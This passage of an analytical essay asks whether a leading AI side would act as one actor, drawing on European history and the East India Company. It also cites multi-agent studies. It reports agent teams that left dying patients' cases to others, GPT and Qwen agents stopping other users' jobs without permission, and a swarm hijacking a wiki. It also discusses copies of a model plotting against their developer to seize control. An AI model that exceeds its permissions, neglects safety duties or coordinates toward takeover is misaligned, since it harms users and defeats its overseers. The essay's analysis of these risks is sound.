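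A developer that waits also loses some of its lead. With rivals four to eight months behind, 60 to 90 days is between a quarter and three-quarters of the gap. A company that waited alone would risk being overtaken after two to four such delays. A law would make its American competitors wait too, but not Chinese developers. Tadepalli's analysis suggests another option, which is to limit the computing power that companies use for research. If chips explain much of the recent speed-up, such a limit would slow research directly. Inspectors may also find it easier to count chips than to judge when one model is "much stronger" than another.

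Poor countries have more time to respond than rival AI developers or those developers' regulators. A country that adopts AI ten years late has years to build power lines and train managers. A government worried about a single developer may have only months between the first sign of a runaway lead and the point when it can no longer enforce a decision.

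## Is the side that pulls ahead one actor or many?

Europe never acted as a single power, so it never had to decide how to use its lead. Its states fought each other throughout their rise, and chartered companies carried out much of the overseas conquest. Phillips and Sharman argue in *Outsourcing Empire* that "company-states" drove European expansion from the seventeenth century onwards. These were for-profit trading firms whose founding charters let them wage war, make peace and govern territory.

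The English East India Company is the best-known example. History Today's *India versus the East India Company* describes how it used force to protect its trade, which brought it into conflict with other merchants and with Asian rulers. Its bases in Bengal, Bombay and Madras each kept a separate army. According to the National Army Museum, these armies were little more than a few guards until the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Within a few years, according to Open's *The First Predator*, 250 clerks and 20,000 Indian soldiers effectively ruled the province. By 1803 the Company had an army of 260,000.

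### Did division help Europe?

The historian Walter Scheidel thinks that division was the root cause of Europe's rise. His book *Escape from Rome* (2019) starts from the failure of anyone to reunite Europe after the Roman Empire fell apart. Han China also fell apart, but a new dynasty reunited China in the sixth century. In a summary of the book for the website Rorotoko, Scheidel accepts that institutions, colonies, trade and new ideas all contributed to modern growth, but he traces them all to competition, both between Europe's states and between the kings, nobles, priests and merchants within them.

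The economist Koyama (2021) sets out this argument in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*. Europe's early medieval kings had lost Rome's tax system, so they had to bargain with their nobles for money. This bargaining led to parliaments and, much later, to states that could raise more revenue than their rivals elsewhere. Thinkers who offended one ruler could flee to another, and because educated Europeans shared a culture, their ideas still reached readers at home. Competition between states also kept European ships going overseas. China's Ming emperors sent out huge fleets in the early fifteenth century, but the voyages ended when opinion at court changed, and China had no rival court to continue them.

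Europe's division also tended to last, because when the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon each tried to dominate the continent, the other powers joined forces against them. Koyama also describes a computer simulation that divides Eurasia into hexagons, each starting as an independent state. The states fight, and their chances of winning depend on terrain and farmland quality. China always ends up united and Europe usually stays divided. This helps to explain why no empire like Rome's arose in Europe again, but it leaves open whether division made Europe rich.

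Koyama is sympathetic to Scheidel but says we don't yet know "how much it mattered". He cites the historian Tonio Andrade, who replies that China was itself often divided and at war before 1683, so competition between states cannot easily explain why European and Chinese weapons differed before then. Andrade does agree that such competition encourages military innovation.

The timing is also a problem for Scheidel's argument. After Rome fell, much of western Europe's economy shrank and stayed poor for at least four centuries, and industrial growth began only about 1,200 years after the fall. A surviving Roman Empire would have had an enormous, peaceful market with a single currency, and it might have industrialised too. Europe's political division had lasted so long that it cannot explain why the continent's rise came when it did, though it may well have been necessary for that rise.

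Even on Scheidel's account, the size of the states mattered. The city-states of ancient Greece and medieval Italy were divided and prosperous, but they lacked the resources to defend themselves against larger neighbours. Europe later had a system of medium-sized states, which were big enough to survive and close enough to learn from each other.

### Would copies of one AI act together?

In AI, the side that pulls ahead could be a company, a state, a bloc of states or the copies of one model. The case for counting the side as a single actor is strongest for the copies, because they start out identical.

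In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that people underestimate what AI systems could do collectively. He imagines a Google run by an AI version of its chief executive. Copies of this AI replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer. A central model absorbs what each copy has learned, so the company no longer spends years training people. Patel thinks the copies could exchange their networks' internal states directly instead of using words, which would eliminate almost all misunderstandings. The copies would also have no careers or interests of their own to put ahead of the company's.

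Patel takes up the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why the best companies don't multiply until they have replaced all the others. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. A company of AI systems could copy its most successful team a thousand times. Patel also cites the economist Ronald Coase's view that firms grow larger as it becomes cheaper to organise work inside them. If both points are right, an automated firm could become far larger than any today and remain a single actor. But Patel says he is only "25% sure" that the essay is roughly right.

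Today's AI teams are much less united. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine agents running on the same Claude model. One agent managed the project and gave each of the other eight a part of the program to write. The agents shared files but could not see each other's reasoning.

One of their tasks was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers required the program to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget was enough to treat only 14 of the 100 test patients. Because 28 of them had sepsis, no program could meet both requirements.

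The single agent usually gave more weight to saving patients, and the team to saving money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. On a task that involved recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a more capable model does not reliably make a more united team.

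The agents mostly kept to the parts they had been given, and none was working against the others. But a team was less likely than a single agent to test the finished program and discover that it would miss dying patients, and agents in teams that did discover this were more likely to leave the problem to someone else. These differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of them, with the authority to change any part of the program.

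All of those agents were at least working on the same project. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each agent a different user to serve. In 77 scenarios, the users had to share something that was in short supply. The researchers compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could send each other messages. They then tried various remedies for the team's mistakes. These are some of the results for Claude Opus 5:

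| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | Team with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everyone, in groups of 4 or 8 |
| A queue for software fixes before a release | Value of fixes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 97% |
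| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In a fourth setting, groups of users ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a special request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the team did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid before receiving it.

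Larger groups did worse. As the number of users sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models or the Chinese model Qwen instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Claude Opus 5 never did this.

Some writers expect identical systems to coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do. Claude Opus 5 agents showed little sign of this with the computing budget, where they achieved only 7 percent of the best possible value when they could not send messages. But these agents served different users and had no common goal, so this was not a fair test of copies that do share a goal. In the clinic, where agents could read shared notes about patients, they did better without messages than with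 them.

Both studies measured how well or how safely teams did ordinary work. Neither tested whether copies would join in a bid for power, and the agents had none of the shared memory that Patel describes. Simple remedies, such as appointing a leader or agreeing on an order of priorities, fixed many of the failures, so a developer that wanted its copies to act together could probably get much closer to Patel's picture than these teams did. As Paliskara and colleagues note, OpenAI has already used many agents working together to obtain its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

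Copies that plotted against their developer would have a harder task, because they would have to agree on a leader and a plan by themselves without anyone noticing. Paliskara and colleagues mention a swarm of agents that hijacked a public wiki, so agents can together cause harm that nobody asked for, but this is much less than a sustained attempt to take control.

A model on sale works for many different people. Copies of it may write software for two competing banks or advise two governments hostile to each other. The copies would all be on one side only if the developer could direct every one of them, or if they shared a goal the developer had not intended, as Kokotajlo's argument about takeover assumes.

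### Companies, states and blocs

A company's owners and chain of command should make it more united than a country, but their control can be loose, as it was in the East India Company. Phillips and Sharman point out that huge distances made it much harder for managers in Europe to control their agents overseas. Copies of an AI system would not have this problem, since a head office could read everything they did.

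But automation might also divide a company's shareholders from its managers. Patel expects AI managers to know almost everything about the business, while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. The shareholders would then find it harder to tell whether the managers were serving them. If the managers' goals differed from theirs, the company would act as one but pursue the managers' goals.

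The company also has to deal with a government. According to the historian William Dalrymple's *The Pillage of an Empire*, investigators found in 1693 that the East India Company was spending £1,200 a year to buy members of Parliament with its own shares. Its governor was imprisoned as a result. Conquest later made the Company far more powerful, but it still depended on Britain. Misrule and financial crises led to government bail-outs, closer supervision and the loss of its trading monopolies. An AI company might escape such control if it became stronger than its own state, but the East India Company never did, even with an army of 260,000.

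Davidson, writing for Forethought, thinks a company would be more likely than a country to make only the trades that help it outgrow the rest of the world. He says a country would probably need unusually strong internal coordination to do this, because its companies compete with one another for foreign sales.

Suppose a country has five AI companies, and any of them could earn $10 billion by selling an advanced machine abroad. Foreign engineers would then copy the machine, which would cost the five companies $40 billion in future profits, or $8 billion each. A single company that owned the whole industry would lose $30 billion by selling, so it would keep the machine at home. But with five companies, the one that makes the sale gains $2 billion, while a company that holds back still loses $8 billion if a competitor sells.

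A government could forbid such sales, but Davidson notes that cutting off friendly democracies would conflict with many Americans' values, such as freedom and prosperity. American companies would also risk losing foreign customers to Chinese competitors. A small group that had seized power would probably care less about either concern.

A bloc of states has no common government, so a shared ideology or fear of a rival has to hold it together. Export controls on chips already require some cooperation between states. Davidson suggests that AI could help members make binding promises not to split the bloc later. He does not explain how such promises would work, and members would have to trust whoever built the system that enforced them.

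Rome enlisted the Italians it had defeated in further wars and shared the gains with them, rewarding their leaders, so when Hannibal invaded, he struggled to persuade them to change sides. Koyama compares this to a criminal gang that compensates its victims by including them in its next crimes. An American-led bloc might likewise have to give its allies access to the best AI, which would make the technology harder to keep secret.

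It also matters whether those who are behind act together. European states repeatedly allied against whichever of them was strongest, whereas Cortés could recruit allies because the peoples of Mexico were divided. If a leading AI company dealt separately with each country that owned something it needed, it could play them off against each other. If those countries acted together, they could demand a share of the technology.

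### What a leader gains and loses by uniting

A united leader can keep its technology at home, devote all its chips to one plan and decide when to use its lead. But it may no longer face the rivalry that produced the lead, as happened in Tokugawa Japan, which stopped improving its guns. One decision can also stop a whole programme, as it did with the Ming voyages. Koyama cites work that likens imperial China to a network in which everything runs through a central hub, which is efficient but less resilient than Europe's many states.

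Automating research with AI could reduce this disadvantage. The research might be cheap enough for a leader to continue without a rival, for profit or medical advances. A single company could also create internal competition. Patel suggests that it might treat its departments as an evolutionary process, giving more money and computing power to those that did best.

Such a contest still needs a reliable way to judge the results. Patel points out, again following Branwen, that a firm's internal plans can drift away from reality unless something outside the firm tests them. Profits and losses provide that test in a market, and war often provided it between states. Some research can be tested without a rival, since a chip's speed, for example, can be measured directly. Other research is easier to misjudge, as when the models in Epoch AI's test reported random variation as progress. A company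 that relied on such reports would have no competitor's product to check them against.

Internal competition might also produce less variety than competition between companies. Teams made of copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas and miss the same things, so a thousand such teams could explore less than three independent companies would. A developer could train several different models to avoid this, but would then lose some of the unity that made copies attractive.

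So automated research would probably weaken the second effect of unity, the loss of rivalry, but not remove it. How much the remaining effect matters depends on how quickly a leader could turn its advantage into control. Japan's guns fell behind over two and a half centuries of peace. If a leader needed only a few years, stagnation would come too late to help anyone else.

The timing of a merger therefore matters. On Scheidel's account, a united Europe would probably never have gained its lead, and an AI industry that merged very early might also progress more slowly. But a government could merge its AI companies, or one company could buy the others, after competition had taken them far ahead. The new owner would inherit everything the rivals had learned from each other and could then stop sharing it. Nobody ever united Europe after competition had put it ahead. Napoleon came closest, but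 by then his neighbours had armies good enough to defeat him.
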